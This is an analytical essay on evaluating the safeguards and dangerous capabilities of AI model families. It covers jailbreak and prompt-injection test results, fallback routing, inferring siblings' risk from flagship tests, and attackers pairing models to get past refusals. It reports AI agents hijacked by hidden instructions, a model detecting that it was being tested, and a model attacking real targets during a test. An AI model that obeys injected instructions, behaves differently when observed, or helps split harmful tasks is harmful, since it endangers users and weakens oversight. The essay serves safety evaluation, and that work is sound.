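In its summary of the GPT-5.6 safeguards, OpenAI names only Sol and Terra as having the classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Luna may have them too, but an evaluator shouldn't assume so. Luna probably does have the other safeguards, such as safety training and real-time scanning of certain conversations, because OpenAI describes them without limiting them to particular models.

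OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with the production safeguards off, using conversations in which an attacker adapts and escalates. It found Sol about as robust as GPT-5.5 but drew no separate conclusion about Terra or Luna.

It does give figures for all three on prompt injection, a different attack, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. In tests that used search and other tools, Terra scored 0.946, the flagship Sol 0.910 and Luna 0.897, where 1 is perfect. Luna's shortfall from a perfect score was nearly twice Terra's. These scores can't replace the missing jailbreak results, because a model that ignores instructions on a web page may still obey a malicious user.

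OpenAI also relies on attackers needing several dangerous answers, so that a single failure matters less. Suppose an attacker needs n answers, and each request gets past the safeguards with probability q. If the attacker repeats each request until it succeeds, the average number of blocked requests along the way is

n(1 − q) / q

In an early test on new biological threat scenarios, OpenAI's safeguards caught 93.5% of testers' key prompts, so q was 6.5%. At that rate, an attacker who needed ten answers would run into about 144 blocks, which should give OpenAI many chances to notice and ban the account. With a jailbreak that works 90% of the time, the attacker would run into only about one block, which is why universal jailbreaks matter. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip for automated searches for them.

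The calculation also shows why developers keep records of users' requests. A classifier that scores each message separately can't detect how many of a user's earlier requests were blocked. Anthropic now requires that all traffic on Mythos-class models be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests.

### Where blocked requests go

Anthropic calls the handover from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 a fallback and tells users when it happens. In early data, it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. SecurityWeek reported that Opus 5 also falls back to Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's apps.

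OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex choose whether to retry a blocked prompt on a lower-capability model. It does this because its cyber safeguards for Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and sometimes stop harmless work. A lower-capability model can still be dangerous, since OpenAI rates even Luna as High in both cyber and biology.

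With fallback, a user who triggers the safeguards can still get whatever the second model can and will provide. For cyber requests to Fable 5.1, switching to Opus 4.8 removes most of the flagship's advantage. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 wrote less than a tenth as many full Firefox exploits as Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, which holds as long as the classifiers flag the requests.

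Fallback does much less to reduce biology skill. Fable 5.1 sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5, which scored almost the same as Mythos 5.1 on both automated tests of planning to acquire a pathogen. In August, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. If Opus 5 is nearly as capable, switching models removes little of that risk, and Opus 5's own refusals and classifiers have to provide the protection. The arrangement still makes sense for ordinary biologists, whose harmless questions often trigger Fable's broad filter.

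A fallback model can also be more willing to help than the model it replaces. Anthropic ran about 720 automated investigations of each set-up and found that Fable 5.1 with fallback behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 without it. The fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic notes that the fallback models are less capable of giving an attacker real help. This is a good answer for cybersecurity but a weaker one for biology, where the models' skills are closer.

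### Hidden instructions and the fallback model

The most detailed evidence on fallback concerns indirect prompt injection, in which a third party uses a hidden instruction to attack an innocent user's agent. The attack succeeds if the agent obeys the instruction, perhaps by forwarding the user's private messages. These tests measure whether an outsider can hijack an agent, not whether a malicious user can jailbreak a model into writing an exploit.

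Anthropic reports several such tests of Fable 5.1 with fallback switched on. The table shows results without the extra probes that Anthropic uses to detect injected instructions. Figures marked "about" are calculated from Anthropic's published percentages and counts.

| Test | Share handled by a fallback model | Attacks that succeeded on a fallback model | Attacks that succeeded on Fable 5.1 itself |
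|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark of known attacks | 23% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| Coding, earlier automated attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 64% | About 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Web browsing | 16% | About 12% | About 0.9% |

In the coding tests, every successful attack occurred after Anthropic's cyber classifier had switched the request from Fable 5.1, which resisted these attacks, to Opus 4.8, which often didn't. Attacks on Sonnet 5, which had no fallback in the earlier coding test, succeeded only 0.3% of the time when it could reason first, compared with 9.26% for Fable 5.1 and its fallback model together. People using the more expensive Fable 5.1 for coding were therefore more exposed to these attacks than people using Sonnet 5.

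However, the fallback model didn't do worse on Gray Swan's benchmark, so the problem depends on the kind of attack. In a fourth setting, where agents operated a computer through its screen, only two of 2,800 attacks succeeded, one on each kind of model.

The coding and browsing tests may also exaggerate the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. Gray Swan trained the earlier coding attacker on older Claude models, and Anthropic first developed the browsing attacks against Opus 4.7, so both may have been better suited to attacking Opus 4.8 than Fable 5.1. The two models also didn't receive the same requests, because Opus 4.8 got only those the classifier had flagged. Running every attack on each model with fallback off would give a fairer comparison.

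Adding Anthropic's injection probes cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, the lowest rate for any Claude model in that test. In web browsing, no attack succeeded once Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that checks the agent's actions.

A developer could avoid fallback by ending the conversation when a classifier fires. Users would then get more refusals, and Anthropic considers an answer from Opus 4.8 far better for them than a refusal from Fable. Evaluators could measure how much risk fallback adds by running the same jailbreaks and injected instructions once with fallback and once with a hard block.

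## When a flagship's test results can stand for a sibling

Running all of these tests on every model in a family takes a lot of time and expert labour, so developers often test the flagship thoroughly and infer from its results whether a sibling has reached a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards under the developer's safety policy. If the flagship is below the threshold and the sibling is weaker than it, the sibling must be below the threshold too.

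### What the inference assumes

Let F be the flagship's ability at the skill in question, S the sibling's ability and T the threshold. Then

if S ≤ F and F < T, then S < T

The logic is valid, but it depends on the sibling being weaker at the particular skill the threshold describes. A lower average on general benchmarks doesn't show this, because a model can know less than another and still be better at operating a computer.

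Special tuning can also make a sibling more capable than the flagship in a dangerous subject. Security training made Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber better than ordinary 3.5 Flash at finding flaws, and a general benchmark might not show such a gain. A developer that uses a flagship's results to judge a sibling should be able to confirm that the sibling had no training in the dangerous subject beyond what the flagship had.

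Testers must also have elicited as much capability from the flagship as an attacker could from the sibling. If they gave the flagship one attempt with basic tools, its score isn't an upper limit on what a cheap sibling can do when an attacker runs it a hundred times in a better scaffold.

A single inequality combines these conditions. Suppose the flagship scores M on a test, the testers missed at most u of its ability, and the sibling leads the flagship on this skill by at most d. The sibling's ability is then at most M + u + d, so it is below the threshold if

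T − M > u + d

For example, suppose the threshold is 60 and the flagship scores 40. If the testers missed at most 10 points and the sibling leads by at most 5, the sibling can't be above 55. If the flagship scored 50 instead, the sibling could be as high as 65, and only a test of the sibling could show whether it is below the threshold. Nobody can measure exactly how many points the testers missed or how far the sibling leads, but a flagship far below the threshold leaves room for errors in both estimates.

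If the flagship is above the threshold, a weaker sibling could be above or below it, so the developer has to test the sibling or treat it as dangerous. But if the sibling is at least as capable as a model above the threshold, the sibling is above it too.

| Flagship's position | Sibling's ability at the same skill | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Far below the threshold | Clearly weaker | The sibling is below |
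| Just below the threshold | Weaker or about equal | Probably below, but the sibling needs its own test |
| Above the threshold | Weaker | Nothing without a test of the sibling |
| Above the threshold | Equal or stronger | The sibling is above |

### Google's Flash models

Google defines each of its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. When it released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025, it relied on tests of the larger Gemini 3 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), Pro had reached no critical level and Flash was less capable, so Google could "rely on results reported for Gemini 3 Pro". Google had also based Flash on Pro, which makes it less likely that Flash has a hidden strength that Pro lacks. The card doesn't show how far Flash trailed Pro on cyber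 or biology tasks.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind no longer described its new Flash model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, as simply less capable than its larger sibling, by then Gemini 3.1 Pro. It acknowledged that 3.5 Flash excelled at coding and agent work, but found no material increase in the abilities relevant to severe risks. Because Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached no critical level, Google DeepMind concluded that 3.5 Flash was unlikely to reach one either.

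The two models' benchmark scores show why the simpler argument would no longer have worked.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-bench 2.1 | Coding in a terminal | 76.2% | 70.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Varied coding tasks | 55.1% | 54.2% |
| MCP Atlas | Multi-step work with software tools | 83.6% | 78.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 78.4% | 76.2% |
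| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult academic questions | 40.2% | 44.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 72.1% | 77.1% |

Google reports 13 results for both models. Flash leads on ten and trails on academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam), abstract puzzles and one of two long-text tests, so which model is weaker depends on the skill. Cyberattacks draw heavily on coding and tool use, where Flash was ahead, so Pro's cyber results were a poor upper limit for Flash. Pro's results were a safer upper limit for biological knowledge, which is closer to what Humanity's Last Exam measures. But a long biology task, such as planning an experiment, may depend as much on agent skills as on knowledge.

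Google did test 3.5 Flash separately for cyber risk and found it below the critical level. It gives a different reason for the test, which is that earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold for cyber. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains that an alert threshold sits below a critical level and warns that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. This is a sensible trigger for separate testing, because an alert means that the gap T − M has become small. But the model card gives no scores from the extra testing, so outsiders can't tell how far below the critical level the model was.

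Under the framework, a later version of a model needs a new full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities or a material increase in performance, and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To look for such changes, Google considers the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and general benchmark scores. It may also run lighter versions of its danger tests, and it may apply the same check to models that aren't at the frontier. The rule leaves a lot to judgement, and general benchmarks can miss a change in one dangerous skill.

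By August 2026, Google was assessing a Flash model in its own right. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports results for each kind of risk, including a test in which biology experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. On average, the model helped the experts only modestly more than the web did, but some obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios tested. Google decided that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not the critical level, partly because experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. The model also reached the alert threshold for cyber.

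The card for 3.5 Flash had mentioned an alert only for cyber. If Google had again relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's test results, it might have missed the biology alert in one of its cheapest models. 3.7 Flash was also better than 3.1 Pro at recognising when it was being tested. A model that can do this could behave differently in tests, which is another reason to test a sibling directly.

### OpenAI's separate ratings

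OpenAI rates each model against two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of risk. It first rated one of its quick, low-effort "Instant" models as High in May 2026. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 Instant that rating in both cyber and biology, although it was weaker than the full GPT-5.5, which the card calls GPT-5.5 Thinking.

To find GPT-5.5 Instant's maximum cyber ability, OpenAI tested it at a much higher reasoning effort than customers would get. Its results closely matched those of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was already rated High, so OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 Instant High too. This kind of comparison works when the reference model is already above the threshold for the rating.

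Results from 13 simulated network attacks show how rough such rankings are. GPT-5.5 Thinking passed twelve scenarios, GPT-5.5 Instant ten and GPT-5.4 Thinking nine. GPT-5.5 Instant passed two that GPT-5.4 Thinking failed, but failed a basic one that every other model passed. Because one success in 16 trials counted as a pass, some of these differences could be luck. The results still show that a model with a lower total can do things that a higher-scoring model couldn't.

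OpenAI also used the ordinary inference, from a more capable model to a less capable one, for GPT-5.5 Instant. It did not test whether the model could speed up AI research, because the model scored lower than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of general ability. This inference holds only if GPT-5.5 Thinking was itself below the threshold for that risk.

Two months later, OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, High in both cyber and biology. A developer that does this doesn't need to work out exactly how far each sibling trails the flagship, but customers of the weaker models may face more safeguards than those models need.

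### A flagship above the highest threshold

The September release of GPT-6 is the clearest example of a flagship that can't stand in for its siblings. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the new flagship, Astra, was the company's first model to reach Critical in cyber. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore needed separate evidence for the two siblings it released later that month, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. (In the GPT-5.6 family, Sol had been the flagship.)

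| Cyber test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for recently disclosed flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| SEC-Bench Pro: finding flaws in JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: successes on 22 targets | 10 | 1 | 1 |

OpenAI rated both siblings High but below Critical, and these results support that. The test on recently disclosed flaws is especially useful because the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. OpenAI suspects that prior exposure to answers inflated scores on the ordinary version of ExploitBench, where GPT-6 Sol reached 81.7%. Inflated scores can make a sibling look closer to its flagship than it is.

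OpenAI also compared GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had judged below Critical in July. An older model can therefore serve as the reference when the current flagship is above the threshold. But which of these two models scored higher depended on how much text they could produce. On ExploitGym, which tests turning known flaws into exploits, GPT-6 Sol did better when both produced similar amounts of text. GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum score, 30.3% compared with 22.1%, but used far more text to do so. If an attacker found a way to make GPT-6 Sol work productively for longer, it might overtake the older model.

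In biology, OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-6 Sol against the Critical threshold but skipped those tests for Luna because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test used for the High threshold. But the High tests mostly concern laboratory procedures and troubleshooting, while the Critical tests include predicting how proteins and viruses behave. A model could therefore score below GPT-5.6 Sol on the High tests and still outperform it on the Critical ones.

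A flagship doesn't always lead on the Critical tests. GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than Astra on two of the four, slightly lower on one and clearly lower on the other. One of the tests where it beat Astra involves predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.534, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529 and Astra 0.528, all below the threshold of 0.600. Luna could easily have beaten GPT-5.6 Sol by a few thousandths, but it would have needed a lead of 0.071 to reach the threshold. Skipping the tests for Luna was reasonable mainly because the reference model was some way below the threshold.

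GPT-6 Sol's successor reached the flagship's cyber rating within two months. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as an efficient model for everyday work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical in cyber and High in biology, but rated only Astra High in AI self-improvement. A sibling's rating applies to one set of weights and one kind of risk, and the next model with the same name needs its own rating.

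### Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Mythos 5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones.

Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 because it is broadly more capable than older models that already had that rating. It concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold because the flagship, Mythos 5, had not, and it judged Opus 5 to be weaker overall at this kind of work. In May, it made a similar comparison and concluded that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Mythos Preview.

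Because of this comparison, Anthropic ran only automated biology tests on Opus 5. It skipped expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance. Its general policy allows it to skip such work for a model that doesn't advance the frontier, since the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment.

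The flagship was close to the CB-2 threshold, though. Anthropic had called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Even a small lead over Mythos 5 could therefore put Opus 5 over the threshold, so the claim that Opus 5 is weaker needs strong evidence.

The automated results give no reason to think that Opus 5 knows less biology or analyses data less well than Mythos 5. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on the biology risk tests and led on eight of nine results from Anthropic's tests of useful life-science skills, including predicting the effects of mutations (47.7% compared with 45.8%), designing proteins (42.5% compared with 41.4%) and extending laboratory protocols (78.4% compared with 68.1%). Most of the leads are small. The exception was finding and fixing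 errors in protocols, where Opus 5 scored 61.1% and Mythos 5 scored 66.7%.

Anthropic's main evidence for ranking Opus 5 lower was a small experiment in protein design. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project on its own. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would attach to GDF-8, which regulates muscle, but not to the nearly identical GDF-11. Mythos 5 ran once and delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 ran twice, at different effort settings. One run gave up on distinguishing the two proteins and delivered 17 unranked designs. The other delivered nothing and went silent for the last eight hours.

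Three runs are very few. If the two models were equally likely to finish and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, there would be a one in three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run. The snapshot was also not the released model, and Anthropic says it has not repeated the experiment at scale.

The way Opus 5 failed is more informative than the count. Both runs got stuck checking their own work, and Anthropic saw the same problem in several other tasks. Opus 5 also fell slightly behind Mythos 5 on the longer version of the RNA design test. Anthropic argues that automated tests miss this weakness because they use well-defined tasks with answers a model can verify, the kind Opus 5 does best. This is plausible, since a later exercise with human teams found a large gap between two newer models, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

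But this weakness may not offer much protection against the attackers CB-2 describes, because a well-resourced team could supervise the model and restart it when it got stuck. Giving up on part of the goal is more serious, since choosing what matters in a project is part of the expertise CB-2 is about. The evidence suggests that Opus 5 was worse at running a long biology project alone, but it doesn't establish that the model was less useful to a competent team.

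Because of the ranking, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of biology protection as Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5's broader blocks. Running the protein experiment ten times with each model would have cost $200,000 if each run used its full budget. If Mythos 5 had then completed eight projects and Opus 5 two, the difference would have been hard to explain by luck, because equally good models would differ by at least that much only about 2% of the time.

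Anthropic's reason for omitting the expert tests is also somewhat circular. It judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5, but those tests could have shown whether that was true. When Google tested 3.7 Flash, some experts obtained far more from it than the average result suggested, which shows that expert testing of a cheaper model can affect its rating.

Anthropic's comparison is much better supported in cybersecurity, where its direct tests of Opus 5 found a clear gap in exploit writing. But that gap disappeared with Opus 5.5, so the comparison couldn't have replaced tests of that model.

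### Safeguard results need separate tests

A flagship's resistance to jailbreaks is little evidence of its siblings' resistance. A weaker model can do less than the flagship, so the flagship's results can limit estimates of its ability, but it may also be easier to jailbreak. On a fixed set of jailbreaks for high-risk biology requests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 97.3% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 85.8% and Luna 73.8%. On the cyber set, however, Luna refused more often than Sol (87.5% against 79.8%), so neither price nor ability is a reliable guide to how often a model refuses. OpenAI ran these tests without the extra safeguards that protect the models in use, so the results don't measure how often real attackers would succeed.

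### Whether the saving is worth it

The best argument for letting a flagship's test results stand for a sibling's is that experts have limited time. Anthropic released at least five new sets of weights between late July and November 2026. A full round of human trials for each would have taken biologists and security specialists away from the most capable models, where new dangers usually appear first. If a sibling really is weaker than a flagship that is far below the threshold, a long trial will almost certainly confirm what the developer already knows and delay a useful product.

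The main objection is that siblings are the models most people can use. A mistake about a cheap, widely available model could expose far more people to harm than one about a flagship restricted to vetted customers. Siblings also often come out after the flagship whose results are used in place of their own, and benefit from training methods developed in the meantime. Gemini 3.5 Flash was newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Opus 5 newer than Mythos 5.

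Automated tests cost much less than full human trials, and a developer can run them on every sibling at high effort with the safeguards off. It can then reserve expert trials for siblings that match the flagship on the relevant skill, or whose flagship is close to a threshold. In biology, Opus 5 matched its flagship, and the flagship was close to a threshold.

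## Adding up the risk of a whole family

If one model in a family refuses a request, an attacker can try another, split the job between two of them, or buy many attempts from the cheapest. A developer that tests each model separately can therefore get reassuring results for all of them and still underestimate the family's total risk.

Suppose a developer sells four models, and a persistent attacker has a 5% chance of getting a working result from each. If the chances are independent, the attacker succeeds with at least one model about 19% of the time. But models in the same family often share training data and classifiers, so an attacker who fails with one will often fail with the rest. This brings the overall chance of success back towards 5%, but it also means a jailbreak for one model may work on several.

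Price and access also affect the total, because they determine how many people try. A rough sum for a family is

expected successes = Σᵢ nᵢ sᵢ cᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of attempts to misuse model i, sᵢ is the share that get past its safeguards, and cᵢ is the chance that the model then completes the task. Take a restricted flagship with 1,000 attempts, of which 1% get past the safeguards and 90% of those succeed. That makes 9 successes. A cheap sibling with 100,000 attempts, a 2% leak and a 10% success rate produces 200.

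The sum's main weakness is that it treats every success as equally harmful. One attack on a power grid could do more harm than 200 thefts from small companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, leaves open how to compare help that makes a population of novices more dangerous with help that lets one actor carry out a large attack. An evaluator should report both the number of likely successes and the most harmful one.

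Most of the misuse Anthropic has caught so far involved sibling models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of distillation, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. In one of the other cases, an espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. In another, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

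These cases are good evidence that the weaker models can contribute to serious harm. They provide much less evidence about whether Fable's safeguards work better, because Fable 5 was on public sale for only about two months of that period, Mythos had few users, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed.

### Two models on one task

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested whether two models could together complete harmful tasks that neither would complete alone. It paired capable models that usually refused harmful requests with weaker ones that usually complied. The capable model did the difficult but harmless work and the weaker one did the harmful part, so the pair could succeed without any safeguard failing.

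In one experiment with 300 tasks, the models had to write working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. GPT-4 judged the results. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model tested, never succeeded alone because it refused.

| Weaker model | Best result alone | Result with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |
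| Claude 3 Haiku | 3% | 4% |

The last row is the only one that pairs two models from the same family, and the pairing gained almost nothing. Haiku refused nearly as consistently as Opus, so the pair lacked a model that would comply. On a second set of 130 tasks, which asked for hacking scripts, Haiku and Opus together succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 11% for Haiku working in steps by itself. That difference is well within the margin of error. Mixtral's success rate on the same tasks rose from 11% to 22% with help from Opus.

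A developer therefore has a good reason to train its cheap models to refuse as reliably as its flagship does. Otherwise, a user can get both models in the pair from that developer. But consistent refusals within the family don't stop a user from bringing in another company's model, as happened in the pairings that gained most.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. A language model wrote the tasks, another graded them, and all the models are now old. Jones and colleagues also did not exhaustively try to jailbreak the stronger models, so a jailbreak might have worked better than combining models on some tasks.

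Later work suggests that combining models adds less when the one that complies with harmful requests is already strong. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), the open model Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% on a set of biology questions by itself and 78% when paired with GPT-5. The larger Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5. Llama-3.1-405B rose from 34% to 71%, but its low starting score partly reflected refusals. Pairing with Gemini 2.5 added more, between 12 and 47 points depending on the open model.

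Criminals already divide work between models. Anthropic found a studio in China that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. A small model from another company suggested replies for the studio's human workers, and an image model made the profile pictures. This was fraud, not hacking or biology, but it shows why one company's records may cover only part of an operation.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten models make 45 pairs and each new release adds more. A sensible minimum would be to test the most capable model, with its safeguards on, in combination with the most compliant model in its family, and then with the best open model. Jones and colleagues recommend repeating such tests for as long as a model is in use, because another company's release can create a new risk.

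### Different rules for different users

A single model can have different safeguards for different groups of users, and the group with the weakest safeguards may not be the public. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, the company's data vendors used its models without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests from May 2025 to April 2026. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

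In April 2026, contractors at such vendors also obtained a key that gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Tests of the public models' safeguards would have missed both problems. An evaluator needs to list each model's access routes (apps, software connections, vendors, staff, trusted partners) and check which safeguards apply to each.

### What policies count as one thing to assess

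Of the four approaches below, Anthropic's comes closest to assessing a family. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic has to give evidence about each model's abilities and safeguards, but it can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. The first report, in February 2026, listed Anthropic's models in order of release.

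The policy sets thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons work, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. It sets none for cyberattacks, a large gap when judging cyber skills, although the Frontier Model Forum had listed a cyber threshold for Anthropic in February. The 186-page August report has no chapter on cyber (ai.rud.is), even though Mythos 5's attacks on real targets during a test were the main reason Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the omission odd. He understood the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with them in practice. For now, Anthropic's published analysis of siblings' cyber skills is mostly in system cards, which each cover one release.

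Another gap is that the August report describes the position on 15 July, before Opus 5 came out on 24 July. The report does cover "Model 2", an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which shows that a family's strongest model on sale may not be the strongest one its developer has.

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lets a developer skip independent outside evaluation of a model if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the comparison rests on benchmark results and on features such as the models' architecture. Usually only the developer of both models has that information, so the exemption is mainly useful for models in the same family. Developers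 also don't have to publish summaries for a model that is "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Claude's product names in an example. If a developer trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it does most of the required work on Opus. This is reasonable if the sibling models are weaker and have similar safeguards. It would be a poor fit for a small model with special cyber training, or for GPT-5.6 Luna if Luna lacks the classifiers that Sol has. Comparing a sibling with its flagship also can't show what a user could do with both.

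California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, sets requirements for both the company and individual releases. A large developer must publish one safety framework that applies to all its frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). It must also send summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to the state. A separate transparency report is due before the release of each new frontier model or "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

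A sibling with new weights will therefore need its own report if it counts as a frontier model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a harder case because they differ only in their safeguards, and a change of safeguards may or may not count as a substantial modification. Anthropic described both in one system card, which is more useful to an evaluator because two reports could make one set of weights look like two models.

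The Frontier Model Forum suggests that its members check models in two steps. A developer first uses the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models need attention, then compares each of those with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have changed materially. The first step could easily miss a distilled sibling, because distillation lets a developer produce a capable model with less computing power when much of the computing was already done to train the teacher. The forum also warns that more computing power doesn't always mean more risk. Developers should compare abilities first when they check siblings.

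### A ledger for July 2026

The table below describes the main Claude models at the end of July 2026. It uses Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, along with the test results already discussed. The cyber figures are full exploits in 250 Firefox trials unless the table states otherwise.

| Model | Skill with safeguards off | Kind of suppression | Who has access | What would remove the suppression | Which model receives blocked requests |
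|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Cyber: 221. Biology: far above experts on a virology test | Refusal training; runtime safeguards that vary by customer | Vetted partners | Anthropic has already lifted part of it; a jailbreak could defeat the refusals | None where the safeguards are off |
| Fable 5 | The same, because the weights are the same | Refusal training; broad cyber and biology classifiers | The public | A jailbreak that also beats the classifiers; theft of the weights | Opus 4.8 |
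| Opus 5 | Cyber: 131. Biology: about equal to Mythos 5 on automated tests | Refusal training; cyber classifiers that allow source-code searches; narrower biology classifiers | The public | A jailbreak; an exemption for a verified defender; theft | Opus 4.8, in Anthropic's apps |
| Opus 4.8 | Cyber: 22. Biology: below Opus 5, above experts | Refusal training; runtime safeguards | The public | A jailbreak; theft | It already receives requests blocked on Fable 5 and Opus 5 |
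| Sonnet 5 | Cyber: no full exploits on ExploitBench. Biology: close to Opus 4.8 | Refusal training; runtime safeguards | The public, at a lower price | A jailbreak; theft | None in Anthropic's coding tests |

All five models rely on refusals and runtime safeguards, so a thief who took the weights would get whatever skill each model has.

The first two rows also show a limit of restricting Mythos 5. Anthropic can choose who uses it, but the computers that run Fable 5 for the public hold the same weights, so stealing the public model would be as valuable as stealing the restricted one. Anthropic's security measures are meant to stop criminals and corporate spies but, according to ai.rud.is, do not cover the most capable state attackers.

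For everyone else, the important question is how hard it is to reach a given level of skill anywhere in the family. If bᵢ is the effort it takes to get past model i's safeguards, and cᵢ is the model's skill, the family's barrier for a task that needs skill x is

B(x) = the smallest bᵢ among models with cᵢ ≥ x

Suppose the flagship has a skill of 90 and takes 1,000 hours to jailbreak, and a sibling has a skill of 85 and takes 100 hours. For a task that needs a skill of 80, an attacker can use the sibling, so the barrier is 100 hours, and making the flagship harder to jailbreak doesn't raise it. The flagship's safeguards matter only for tasks that need a skill above 85.

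In biology, the weakest point in July was probably Opus 5, which nearly matched Mythos 5 on automated tests but had narrower protections than Fable 5. Once Opus 5 went on sale, users could avoid Fable 5's broad blocks by choosing Opus 5 from the start, so those blocks protected less than before, though Fable 5 itself had not changed. The size of that loss depends on whether Anthropic is right that Mythos 5 is better than Opus 5 at long biology projects.

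In cyber, the weakest point depended on the task. For finding flaws in source code, it was Opus 5, which anyone could use for this. Opus 5 was probably also the weakest point for attacks on small, poorly protected networks, if a user could get past its classifiers. For difficult exploits, Mythos 5 still had a clear lead, and the safeguards on Fable 5 and the vetting of Mythos 5's users mattered most.

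The risk assessment for a family has to be updated with each release. When Opus 5.5 matched Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's cyber tests in September, preventing people from using the family to develop difficult exploits came to depend on Opus 5.5's safeguards too.

### Copies made by other companies

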